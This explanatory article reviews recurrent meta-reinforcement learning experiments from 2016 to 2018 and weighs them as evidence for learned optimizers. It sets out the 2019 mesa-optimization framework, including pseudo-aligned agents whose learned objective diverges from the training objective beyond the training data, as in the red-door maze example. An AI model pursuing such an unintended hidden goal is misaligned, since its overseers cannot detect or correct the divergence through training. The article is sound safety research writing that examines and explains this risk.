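# Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, 2016 to 2018, as early evidence about learned optimization

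## How a network can learn while its weights stay fixed

Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning trains a neural network to pick up new tasks quickly. Researchers train the network by trial and error on a large family of related tasks, then fix its weights and give it a new task from the same family. Its performance still improves over the first few attempts. Two groups published the method in November 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues at UC Berkeley and OpenAI presented it in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind presented it in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both groups described the result as a second learning algorithm that nobody had written, running inside the trained network.

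The work drew the attention of people concerned with AI safety in June 2019, when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They worried that training might produce a model that is itself an optimizer, with an objective its programmers never chose, and thought these recurrent networks were probably the closest thing to such a model in existing machine learning. Judging that comparison requires knowing how the networks work and what they meant by "optimizer".

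### Reinforcement learning and memory

Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards instead of from worked examples. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, explains it with a bird looking for food. The bird is the agent. At each step, it is in some state (where it is and what it sees) and takes an action, which leads to a new state and perhaps a reward, here a worm. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, here a day of foraging. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted slightly. This is difficult partly because the agent must trade off exploitation against exploration. The bird can return to the field that had many worms yesterday or try a field it has never searched, which may be better or worse.

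In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical strengths of its connections. A training algorithm lets the network act, records what happens, and slightly adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable. This method works, but it is slow. Duan and colleagues pointed out that the Atari-playing systems of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of continuous play to master a game, while the human player used for comparison had two hours.

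A plain feedforward network has no memory. If the same state comes in twice, the same action probabilities come out. A recurrent network also carries a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each time step to the next. Writing $\theta$ for the weights, $s_t$ for the current state of the task, $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ for the last action and the reward it brought, the network computes

$$h_t = f_\theta(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, h_{t-1})$$

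and then picks its next action with probabilities that depend on $s_t$ and $h_t$. The function $f_\theta$ can stay exactly the same for the whole of the agent's working life while $h_t$ changes at every step. Anything the network retains about the task in front of it has to be in $h_t$.

### The two loops

An ordinary recurrent agent trained on one maze stores the solution to that maze in its weights. Meta-reinforcement learning prevents this by constantly changing the maze. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure roughly as follows.

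1. Sample a task from the training distribution and set the hidden state to its starting value.
2. Let the network act in that task for a whole trial, which may contain several episodes. At every step, feed it the current state, its own last action and the reward that followed.
3. Carry the hidden state across the boundaries between episodes, and clear it only when the trial is over.
4. Adjust the weights so as to raise the expected total reward per trial, and go back to the beginning with new tasks.

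The adjustment of the weights is outer training. Whatever the network does between the start and the end of a trial, with its weights fixed, is the inner algorithm. (The 2016 papers do not agree on words: Wang and colleagues call one sampled task an "episode" and a single choice within it a "trial". Here a trial is always one sampled task.)

Nothing about the outer training is exotic. Duan and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization and Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic method, both standard algorithms. Two choices in the set-up do most of the work. One is the quantity that outer training maximizes,

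$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\,\right]\right],$$

where $M$ is a task drawn from the distribution $p(M)$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the inner sum runs over every step of the trial, not just over one episode. Suppose a trial gives the agent two episodes in the same maze, with the target in the same place. Time spent searching in the first episode costs reward there, but a network that still has the target's location in its hidden state can go straight to it in the second. Because the sum covers both episodes, outer training credits the search with what it earned later. Nobody has to write an exploration rule.

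The other choice is to give the reward to the network as an input, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning only the training algorithm receives it. Duan and colleagues also supplied a flag marking the end of each episode. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input and kept the others, their network performed at chance level.

After training, the experimenters set the learning rate to zero and test the network on newly sampled tasks. Any improvement within a trial must then come from changes in the activations.

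Wang and colleagues credit the general idea to Hochreiter and colleagues, who in 2001 trained recurrent networks on families of supervised problems, giving the network the previous step's correct answer at each step. Those networks also kept improving at new problems while their weights stayed fixed. The 2016 papers replaced the correct answer with a reward, which is a weaker signal because it measures only the action the agent took. The agent therefore has to choose which data to collect.

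In MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), which Beck and colleagues present side by side with RL², outer training searches for good initial weights, and the network then adapts to a new task by ordinary gradient steps on those weights. MAML's designers wrote this inner algorithm, so they can say exactly what it is. In a recurrent method such as RL², researchers write only the outer algorithm. They have to examine the trained network to find out what the inner algorithm is, and whether "algorithm" is the right word for it.

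### Counting wins and losses

The simplest tasks in this literature are bandit tasks, named after slot machines. The agent has a few arms to pull. Each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability, which the agent does not know, and 0 otherwise. The first experiment of Wang and colleagues used two arms and 100 pulls per task. For every new task, the experimenters drew each arm's payoff probability independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The network had 48 recurrent units and trained on 20,000 such tasks.

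This task is small enough to work out by hand what a good learner should do. Call the arms A and B, and suppose the agent has pulled A four times, with three wins and one loss, and has not touched B. Before any pulls, every payoff probability $p$ between 0 and 1 was equally likely for A. The chance of three wins and a loss is proportional to $p^3(1-p)$, so after the four pulls the agent's belief about $p$ should have that shape, and its average is

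$$\frac{3+1}{4+2} \approx 0.67.$$

The general rule for an arm with $w$ wins in $n$ pulls is $(w+1)/(n+2)$, as though the arm had started out with one win and one loss already on its record. For B, with no pulls, the rule gives 1/2. (This is the textbook treatment; Jacko (2019), surveying the two-armed bandit problem, uses the same win-or-lose payoffs and the matching family of beliefs, the Beta distributions.)

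If one pull remains, the agent should take A. If 96 remain, B may be worth trying, because it has a one in three chance of being the better arm. An agent that knew which arm was better would win about 74% of its pulls on average, against 67% for one that stays with A, a difference of nearly seven wins over 96 pulls. Trying B once gives up only about a sixth of a win on average. The right action therefore depends on the agent's estimates, how uncertain they are, and how many pulls remain in which to use what it learns.

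All of this can be worked out from four numbers: the wins and losses on A and the wins and losses on B. The order of the outcomes doesn't matter. The four counts add up to the number of pulls made, so in a trial of fixed length they also give the number remaining. After 100 pulls there are $4^{100}$ possible histories but only 176,851 possible sets of counts, and an agent that keeps only the counts loses nothing relevant to its next choice. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The hidden state can be any pattern of activations from which the rest of the network can recover the right choice, even if it doesn't contain the counts themselves. The argument so far doesn't show which pattern outer training finds.

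Outer training pushes a network towards this arithmetic even though nobody tells it about priors or averages. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Across all the training trials in which the first four pulls of A gave three wins and a loss, the next pull of A wins two times in three, because the experimenters drew the payoffs uniformly. That frequency is the correct Bayesian estimate, so a network that adjusts its choices to reward is adjusting them to the estimate, without having to perform the calculation in the form given above. Ortega and colleagues describe the samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule".

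It also follows that the inner algorithm fits the training tasks and not bandits in general. Wang and colleagues trained other networks on pairs of arms whose payoff probabilities always added up to one, $p_B = 1 - p_A$. In these tasks, a loss on A counts as a win for B. When $p_A$ is again uniform, three wins and a loss on A put the estimate for B at 0.33 instead of 0.5, although the agent has never pulled B. The architecture and the outer training can be the same as before, with only the family of tasks changed. A good learner for this family would misjudge independent arms.

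### The hidden task

The same set-up can also be described without a second learning algorithm. Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment. In a partially observable problem, the agent observes only part of the state and has to infer the rest. Beck and colleagues show that meta-reinforcement learning is a special case of this kind of problem. Let the full state be the pair $(M, s_t)$, where $M$ identifies the current task and $s_t$ is the agent's situation in it. The agent observes $s_t$, its last action and its last reward, but not $M$. One long episode of this larger problem is then one trial of the original problem.

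A policy that responds only to the present observation does badly here. The bandit is the extreme case, since the agent cannot distinguish one pair of arms from another until it pulls them. With independent uniform payoffs, a policy without memory wins half its pulls on average, whichever arms it prefers. The best policy must depend on the history of the trial, or on a summary that preserves what matters in it. The four counts are one such summary, and a more general one is the probability of each possible task given everything observed so far. Duan and colleagues also note that where different tasks call for different strategies, the agent has to act on its belief about which task it is in.

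The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward for an agent that starts with the true distribution of tasks as its prior and updates its beliefs correctly. It explores only when the expected gain in later reward outweighs the immediate reward given up. Computing this policy exactly is infeasible for all but a few simple problems, which is a large part of the reason to train a network to approximate it. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the network mimics the Bayes-optimal policy if outer training has converged to its optimum, which real training runs may not do. The policy is also optimal specifically for the training distribution, and Beck and colleagues warn that a network trained on a narrow set of tasks may generalize poorly outside it.

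The same network can be described as a learner that has found out that A gives high rewards, or as a fixed policy whose inputs include the results of the last four pulls. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, says that one can "(theoretically)" separate RL² into an inner and an outer learning stage, although there is only one recurrent network. The qualification is fair because, although the loops are clearly separate in time, with the outer loop changing the weights and the inner loop leaving them fixed, no component of the network can be labelled "the learning algorithm", at least not before someone has examined the network.

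### What the 2019 paper meant by an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer by what goes on inside a system, so neither description is enough to tell whether such a network is one. In their definition, an optimizer internally searches possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A planning program qualifies because it generates plans and scores them. So does the procedure that trains a neural network, which searches through possible weights.

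A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition. It reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it performs no search and contains no objective. A person optimized the cap earlier by searching for a shape that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of most image classifiers, which training has selected for low error but which do not in general search for anything. A high score in a bandit task is therefore no evidence by itself that the network is an optimizer, since a sufficiently good fixed rule could earn the same score.

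When training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, the training process is called the base optimizer and the model a mesa-optimizer. The base objective is the criterion the training process selects for. In reinforcement learning this is usually expected reward, and in the two-loop set-up it is the expected total reward over a trial. The mesa-objective is the criterion the model uses in its own search. Programmers write down only the base objective, so the mesa-objective is whatever criterion outer training found that produced good results on the training tasks. A model that performs no search has no mesa-objective, even if its behaviour looks purposeful.

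"Mesa" was chosen as the opposite of "meta". Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that meta-optimization adds a level of optimization above the expected one, whereas mesa-optimization adds one below. The pairing is a little confusing here, because meta-learning researchers set out to obtain a learning algorithm, while the worry of 2019 was mostly about optimizers that arise unintentionally in systems trained for some other job. Hubinger and colleagues noted that meta-learning can also be done *through* mesa-optimization, and gave the two 2016 papers as examples, though they reported the inner learning algorithm only as something the researchers "claim". By "mesa-optimizer" they meant the network itself, if the computation it carries out is a search of the right kind, rather than a separate agent inside it.

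The idea is older than the word, which was new in 2019. It was previously called "optimization daemons", the title of an article on Arbital, a site for explanatory writing. The LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the article to "probably" 2016. The main example in Arbital's *Optimization daemons* is natural selection, which optimized organisms for reproduction and in one case produced brains that pursue goals of their own. Hubinger and colleagues kept the example, adding that people who decide not to have children do badly by evolution's standard, but called it only an evocative analogy. They dropped the older name because its origin in discussions of humans and evolution gave it anthropomorphic connotations.

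"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that a mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the base objective in ways that training does not reveal. It calls a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if the two objectives agree on the training data but not robustly beyond it, and robustly aligned if they also agree elsewhere. In its example, an agent is trained to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, an objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red scores everything the agent does exactly as the base objective does, so training reward cannot distinguish the two objectives.

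In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, in which case it was robustly aligned, at least in this respect. It may instead walk just as efficiently to a red object, which is pseudo-alignment. Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that it may also fail to generalize at all. In that case it can no longer navigate well or earn reward, and its lack of skill makes it mostly harmless. An agent that heads for the red object can still navigate well, but it uses that skill to pursue a goal that nobody gave it.

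## What the experiments of 2016 to 2018 found

The networks in these experiments had between a few dozen and a few hundred recurrent units, and many of the tasks were simple enough for researchers to compare the networks with hand-written algorithms. The evidence is mostly about behaviour, specifically how well the networks adapted to new tasks while their weights were frozen. In some papers, researchers also examined the activations, but not closely enough to identify the inner algorithm.

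### Earlier networks that learned with fixed weights

The DeepMind group later traced the idea to experiments that Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell summarized in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (2001). They reasoned that a recurrent network with random weights is already a learning machine, though a very inefficient one, so ordinary gradient descent on its weights should improve it. One family of problems was the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND and XOR. A network with six memory cells and six ordinary units saw 256 random examples of one function, then 256 of another, and so on. After training, it needed about ten examples to adjust each time the function changed.

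All sixteen functions had appeared in training, however, and the memory cells held a four-digit binary code for the one in use, so the network was closer to recognizing a function than to learning one. A larger network, trained on quadratic functions with six random coefficients, needed about 35 examples per function. It could not have chosen from a memorized list, because the coefficients vary continuously. Of the recurrent designs tested, only the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, succeeded fully. Its memory cells keep their contents from one step to the next by default, and trained gates control what enters and leaves them. DeepMind's later meta-reinforcement learning networks were all LSTMs.

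Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, attached an external memory to a network and trained it to label handwritten characters. Each trial used five kinds of character, and the researchers reassigned the labels at random so that the weights could not store them. After 100,000 trials, they stopped training and tested the network on characters it had never seen. It labelled 82.8% correctly on their second appearance and 98.1% on their tenth. Human participants scored 57.3% and 92.4%, and a plain LSTM scored 49.5% and 62.5%.

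Both groups wanted a fast learner. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, wanted an optimizer, and trained a recurrent network to be one. Their LSTM, with two layers of 20 units, took the place of the hand-written rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. For each weight, it received the slope of the loss and returned a change $g_t$, so that

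$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t.$$

The outer training rewarded low loss summed over the whole run. On a small digit-recognition network, the LSTM beat four standard optimizers with tuned learning rates, both over the 100 steps it had trained for and over 200. It still worked when the researchers doubled the number of hidden units or added a second hidden layer, but it failed when they replaced the sigmoid activation function with the ReLU, another common one. According to *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017), the loss also rises dramatically when the LSTM runs for much longer than 200 steps. The system as a whole is built to search for low loss, but the loss function is outside the LSTM, which receives only that function's slopes.

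### Bandits with up to fifty arms

The network of Duan and colleagues had 256 gated recurrent units, which are similar to LSTM units. Its first tasks were bandits with independent, uniformly drawn payoffs, like the one worked through above, but with 5, 10 or 50 arms and 10, 100 or 500 pulls. The hand-designed competitors included these:

- The greedy rule pulls the arm with the best estimated payoff so far and never explores on purpose.
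- UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's estimate, larger for arms with few pulls, and takes the arm with the highest total.
- Thompson sampling draws a random guess at each arm's payoff from the current belief about it, then pulls the arm with the highest guess.
- The Gittins index gives each arm a single number that reflects both its estimated payoff and the value of finding out more. Pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal when the pulls go on forever and later rewards count for less.

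Duan and colleagues gave the Bayesian methods the true distribution of payoffs and tuned any adjustable settings separately for each task size. The table shows some of their results as total reward averaged over 1,000 bandit tasks.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
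| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

At ten pulls, the greedy rule does almost as well as the network, so these results are weak evidence that the network explores sensibly. At 100 pulls, the network wins four to seven more times than the greedy rule and matches the best hand-designed methods. At 500 pulls and 50 arms, it wins about 25 fewer times than the Gittins index and also trails UCB1. Its gain over random play in that setting is about 88% of the Gittins index's.

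The network's scores above the Gittins index do not exceed the optimum, because the index is optimal for endless discounted play and these trials were short. The researchers could also compute the index only approximately.

*RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning* also examined why the network fell short of the Gittins method at 500 pulls. The same architecture was trained to imitate the Gittins method's choices instead of being trained on reward, and it then matched the Gittins method on test tasks. So 256 units were enough to hold a strategy of that quality, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. A network's score in these papers therefore partly measures how well the outer training went.

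### Random decision problems and mazes

In a bandit task, an action affects only the current reward. To make actions affect later rewards too, Duan and colleagues generated random decision problems with ten states and five actions. Each action in each state had its own random probabilities of leading to the other states and its own average reward. An episode lasted ten steps, and a trial contained 10 to 100 episodes.

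With 10 episodes, the network earned 156.2 on average, against 150.2 for the best of six designed algorithms and 100.1 for random play. Its lead shrank in longer trials. At 50 episodes it was barely ahead (936.1 against 930.7), and at 100 it fell behind four of the six, with 1,913.7 against 1,973.9 for the best. Duan and colleagues thought the network did better in short trials because it exploited sooner. Ten episodes are too few to estimate such a problem properly, they reasoned, and the network had trained for exactly that situation. They attributed the deficit at 100 episodes to the outer training problem getting harder as trials lengthen.

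In the maze experiment, the agent saw a 40-by-30-pixel image of the view from inside a randomly generated maze and had to find a target. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the target, and lost 0.04 per time step and a small amount for bumping into walls. Each trial consisted of two episodes in the same maze. Training used 1,000 maze-and-target layouts, and testing used 1,000 others.

On the test mazes, the average successful path took 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The second path was at least as short as the first in 91.7% of mazes. Duan and colleagues also tested the network outside its training conditions, in mazes with sides of nine cells instead of five and with up to five episodes instead of two. In the larger mazes, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8, and the second path was at least as short as the first in only 71.4% of cases. Extra episodes brought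 no further improvement, and in the small mazes the average path in the fifth episode took 43.9 steps, slightly more than in the second.

These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs with different random starting weights. Even the best agent sometimes searched in the second episode as if it had never found the target. It had learned to make imperfect use of one earlier visit to a maze, and the results give no evidence that it would keep improving with more practice.

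### Families of tasks with something in common

Wang and colleagues saw the two 2016 papers as complementary. The bandits and decision problems in the Berkeley and OpenAI paper had little structure for a learner to exploit, whereas Wang and colleagues were interested in families of tasks that share a pattern.

They began with the plain two-armed bandit. They measured regret, the expected reward an agent loses by pulling the worse arm:

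$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right),$$

where $\mu^*$ is the payoff probability of the better arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm the agent pulled at step $t$. They tried 100 combinations of learning rate and discount factor, picked the best five on 150 test tasks, and reported results on 150 others. The 48-unit network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB but higher regret than the Gittins index.

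The next experiments used two arms whose payoff probabilities added up to one. The probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 in the easy family, 0.75 and 0.25 in the medium family, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the hard family. In a fourth family, one probability was drawn uniformly and the other was one minus that value. The researchers trained networks on each of these families and on independent arms, then tested every network on all five.

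Networks trained on linked arms did about as well on linked tasks as the Gittins index, and better than the network trained on independent arms. On independent arms, they did worse than that network, as one would expect. But a network trained on the easy or medium family did about as well on the hard family as one trained on it, or marginally better, though training on the hard family transferred poorly to the other families. All of these tests changed only the payoff probabilities and kept the number of arms, the length of the trial and the meaning of the reward the same as in training.

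An eleven-armed bandit task tested whether the network would give up immediate reward for information. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, with the position of the good arm changing from trial to trial. The eleventh arm never gave more than 1, but its exact reward identified the good arm. A reward of 0.2, for example, meant arm 2. Each trial had five pulls. An agent that tries the ten arms one by one until it finds the good one averages 11 points. One that first pulls the eleventh arm, for 0.55 on average, and then pulls the good arm four times averages 20.55. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then went straight to the good one. Thompson sampling searched through the arms, even when given the true distribution.

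In the fourth bandit experiment, the payoffs changed during the trial, slowly in some trials and quickly in others. A simple model from psychology, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, helps in describing the result. It keeps an estimate $V$ of an arm's value and moves it towards each new reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V).$$

The rule's learning rate $\alpha$ should be high when payoffs change quickly, because old results soon become irrelevant. Wang and colleagues found that the network had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling, and the rule with its best fixed rate, 0.5. When they fitted the rule to the network's choices, the fitted rate was higher in fast-changing trials. This fitted rate describes the network's choices, and nobody had located it inside the network. The fit also improved when they allowed for some unexplained choices, so they concluded that the network was not running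 exactly this rule.

### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to separate two ways of learning from reward. A model-free learner keeps a score for each action and repeats those that were rewarded, while a model-based learner also uses a model of where each action leads to decide which one to take. The actor-critic method that trained these networks is model-free, and Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether it could still produce a network that behaves in a model-based way.

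One round of the task goes as follows, with the probabilities from the group's 2018 version.

1. The agent chooses between two actions, A1 and A2.
2. A1 leads to state S1 with probability 0.8 and to state S2 with probability 0.2. For A2, the probabilities are the other way round. The likelier transition is the common one, and the other is uncommon.
3. The state then pays a reward or pays nothing. One of the two states is rich and pays with probability 0.9, while the other pays with probability 0.1. The agent has to find out which is which.
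4. The next round starts. Occasionally, the rich and poor states swap without warning.

The transition probabilities are the same in every trial, so outer training can build them into the weights. Which state is rich varies, so any record of it must be in the hidden state.

The telling case is a reward after an uncommon transition. Suppose the agent chooses A1, lands in S2 against the odds, and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat A1, since A1 was followed by a reward. But the reward is really evidence about S2. If either state was equally likely to be the rich one beforehand, the probability that it is S2 is now 0.9, and the best way to get back to S2 is A2. Leaving aside the small chance of a swap, A2 now wins with probability

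$$0.8 \times 0.82 + 0.2 \times 0.18 \approx 0.69,$$

where 0.82 and 0.18 are the chances of a reward in S2 and S1 given what the agent has seen. A1 wins with probability 0.31. A model-based learner therefore tends to switch.

| Last round | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat the action | repeat the action |
| Uncommon transition, reward | repeat the action | switch |
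| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Uncommon transition, no reward | switch | repeat the action |

The network's choices in 2016 followed the right-hand column. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and six colleagues found the same pattern in eight separate training runs, reported in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). They trained each network on 10,000 trials of 100 rounds and froze the weights for the test. They also compared one network's prediction errors, the gaps between the reward it got and the reward it predicted, with those of two reference algorithms. The model-based algorithm's errors accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's errors, and the part unique to the model-free algorithm's errors accounted for almost none.

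Wang and colleagues pointed out that the network's choices, which look like planning, could also come from a model-free system that represents the state of the task in a suitable way. They wrote that "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates". In this task, all that matters is whether S1 or S2 is currently rich. If the hidden state tracks this, the weights can map the first case to A1 and the second to A2, and the network never needs to look ahead.

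Wang and Kurth-Nelson argued that the influence of rewards several rounds back rules out one alternative, model-free mechanism. But their own model-based reference algorithm also worked by tracking a belief about which state was rich. A close match to it cannot separate look-ahead from a learned response to that belief. This matters for the 2019 definition, which requires a search, and choices in a task this small are poor evidence for one. (Later researchers examined the activations of such networks directly.)

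### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one covering food and the other covering an empty well. The same object hid the food for several rounds, while the objects' left and right positions changed at random. Harlow then repeated the task with new pairs of objects. After a lot of practice, the monkeys guessed on the first round with a new pair and chose correctly from the second round on.

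Wang and colleagues turned this into a task with photographs on a simulated screen. The agent had to look at a central cross and then rotate its view to one of two photographs. It gained 1 point for choosing one photograph and lost 1 point for choosing the other, and these rewards stayed the same throughout the trial. The researchers used 1,000 photographs for training and a separate 1,000 for testing. Like the practised monkeys, the successful networks guessed once and then always chose the right photograph, although they had never seen either one.

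Many networks did not reach top performance. With the best training settings, 43% of runs reached it with two stacked LSTMs and 26% with one. Wang and Kurth-Nelson repeated the task with six rounds per trial, and 14 of 50 networks reached the maximum. The slowest of those 14 took more than fifty times as long as the fastest to get from chance to peak performance.

A simpler strategy than remembering each picture's role might explain the result. Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained networks on a variant in which the losing picture was new in every round, and performance was just as good. This is a weak control, because a network could solve the variant by choosing whichever picture looks familiar. Wang and colleagues mention a better control, in which one picture came back in every round beside a new one. The returning picture was the winner in some trials and the loser in others, so choosing the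 familiar picture would fail half the time. The same kind of network still solved this variant.

### Dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

In the standard account of how the brain learns from reward, dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, which gradually adjust the strengths of connections between other neurons, much as outer training adjusts weights. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, had also shown activity that resembled a separate reinforcement learning algorithm. In their 2018 paper, Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed that dopamine-driven learning over many related tasks shapes the prefrontal network until its activity can do the fast learning by itself.

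Six simulations of published experiments on monkeys, rats and people, including the two-step and Harlow tasks, supported the theory. All the networks had frozen weights during testing, and most had 48 LSTM units.

In another experiment, Wang and Kurth-Nelson recreated a bandit task in which payoffs alternated between stable and volatile periods. People use a higher learning rate in the volatile periods, and so did the network, after training on 40,000 trials with changing volatility. The activity of about 37% of its units tracked how volatile the task was at the time. The network's learning rate rose and fell with the task while the rate of the outer training stayed constant, which is good evidence that the network had learned a different algorithm from the one that trained it. Wang and Kurth-Nelson stress that the network's learning rates were also orders of magnitude larger than the outer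 rate of 0.00005. That is weaker evidence, because the outer rate scales changes to connection weights, while the network's rate is the share of a prediction error that goes into a value estimate.

Two simulations tested networks on situations that their training had not covered exactly. The volatility test used a fixed schedule of stable and alternating blocks, whereas in training the switches had come at random and the payoffs had been somewhat different. In a task based on experiments in which monkeys chose between two targets, the researchers left ranges of payoff probabilities out of training. The network matched its choices to the payoffs in those ranges too, but this was interpolation, because the omitted ranges lay between ones it had trained on.

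Another simulation examined prediction errors that reflect inference. Monkeys had learned that exactly one of two targets gave a reward at any time. When a monkey found that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other target also changed before it tried that target again. The network's prediction errors showed the same effect.

One simulation recreated an experiment in which researchers blocked or triggered dopamine signals in rats. Each rat chose between a lever that gave a small, certain reward and one that gave a large, uncertain reward. Blocking dopamine when a lever delivered a reward made the rat favour that lever less, and triggering dopamine when the risky lever gave nothing made the rat favour it more. In the simulation, the certain option gave a reward of 1, and the risky option gave a reward of 4 with probability 0.5 in some trials and 0.125 in others. For this task,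 Wang and Kurth-Nelson changed the architecture so that the part choosing actions received the reward prediction error as an input instead of the reward. They could then alter that input, for example by subtracting 4 whenever the risky option delivered a reward.

The network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats' did, even though its weights were frozen and the actual payoffs had not changed. The only change was to the number the network received. In the standard account, the rats' behaviour changes because dopamine alters connections between neurons. The simulation shows that a change in activity alone could produce the effect, but it cannot show which of the two happens in a rat.

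Wang and Kurth-Nelson looked for a qualitative resemblance to the animal data, not a close fit. That limits the support for the theory, since any system that does well at one of these tasks will resemble an animal that also does well at it. But they also made falsifiable predictions. Disrupting dopamine during initial training should prevent model-based behaviour from developing, and inactivating the prefrontal cortex should remove the model-based component from dopamine signals.

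Neuroscientists have since studied the theory in living brains. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, attribute the process to one part of the prefrontal cortex. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, attribute it to changing patterns of prefrontal activity. These findings help answer whether brains learn in this way, but they don't establish what the artificial networks compute.

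### What the authors claimed, and whether they had looked for it

Duan and colleagues proposed representing a "fast" reinforcement learning algorithm as a recurrent network and learning it from data instead of designing it themselves. They were fairly restrained about the result, claiming performance comparable to that of theoretically optimal algorithms "in small-scale settings" and naming the outer training as an immediate bottleneck.

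The DeepMind group made the stronger claim. In 2016, Wang and colleagues wrote that the network's dynamics "implement a second, quite separate RL procedure", which could differ in arbitrary ways from the algorithm that trained the network. In 2018, Wang and Kurth-Nelson called this learned procedure "full-fledged" and gave three reasons: it balances exploration against exploitation, it represents how much reward to expect, and it progressively adjusts its policy. The experiments support the first and third as descriptions of behaviour. The second is partly built in, because actor-critic training gives the network a separate output for expected reward and trains that output to be accurate. None of the three requires the network to search through options and score them, so the whole claim could be true even if the network is not an optimizer as the term was defined in 2019.

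In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Matt Botvinick* episode, Matthew Botvinick, a co-author of both DeepMind papers, described the effect as something the group noticed while looking at what happens when a recurrent network trains on a series of related tasks. He said the outcome "seemed almost magical to us". The group then designed the published experiments to demonstrate it. Botvinick said "you can't avoid this happening" given memory, reinforcement learning and related tasks, and he contrasted the effect with meta-learning methods that somebody has to engineer.

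Most networks in the picture task never reached top performance. Wang and Kurth-Nelson wrote that the meta-learning effect depends on inputs that include recent actions and rewards, and on network activity that lasts long enough to preserve them.

The evidence better supports a weaker version, that the effect can arise when nobody is aiming for it. Wang and colleagues pointed to a navigation agent that Mirowski and colleagues, also at DeepMind, had built in 2016. It explored a maze whose goal moved to a new place each episode. The agent took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on each return, while a network without memory did not improve this way. Mirowski and colleagues had not described this as meta-learning. Their agent had a recurrent memory, received its last action and reward as inputs, and trained on a task that kept changing. Someone who only wanted the agent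 to navigate could reasonably have made all of these choices.

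## Were they learned optimizers? The case for and the case against

A public argument began in August 2020 over what the frozen networks had shown. Adam Scholl took the DeepMind group's results as a sign that training would often produce learned optimizers. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the results were no evidence of this, because basic reinforcement learning theory predicts them. Evan Hubinger agreed with Shah about the evidence, even though he had called this research the closest existing case in his own 2019 paper. The dispute was about what the measurements imply, and partly about what "optimizer" means, rather than about the measurements themselves.

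### A second learner that nobody wrote

In his argument, Scholl drew on the 2018 paper and on episode 106 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview with Matthew Botvinick, then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research.

1. The networks keep improving at a new task after the researchers freeze the weights, so some learning must be happening in the activations.
2. Nobody wrote that learning procedure. It appears when a system has memory, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains its weights, and the training tasks are related.
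3. These conditions are general enough that many future systems will meet them.
4. Reinforcement learning will therefore often produce systems that contain a second learning algorithm, and this is evidence that learned optimizers will be common.

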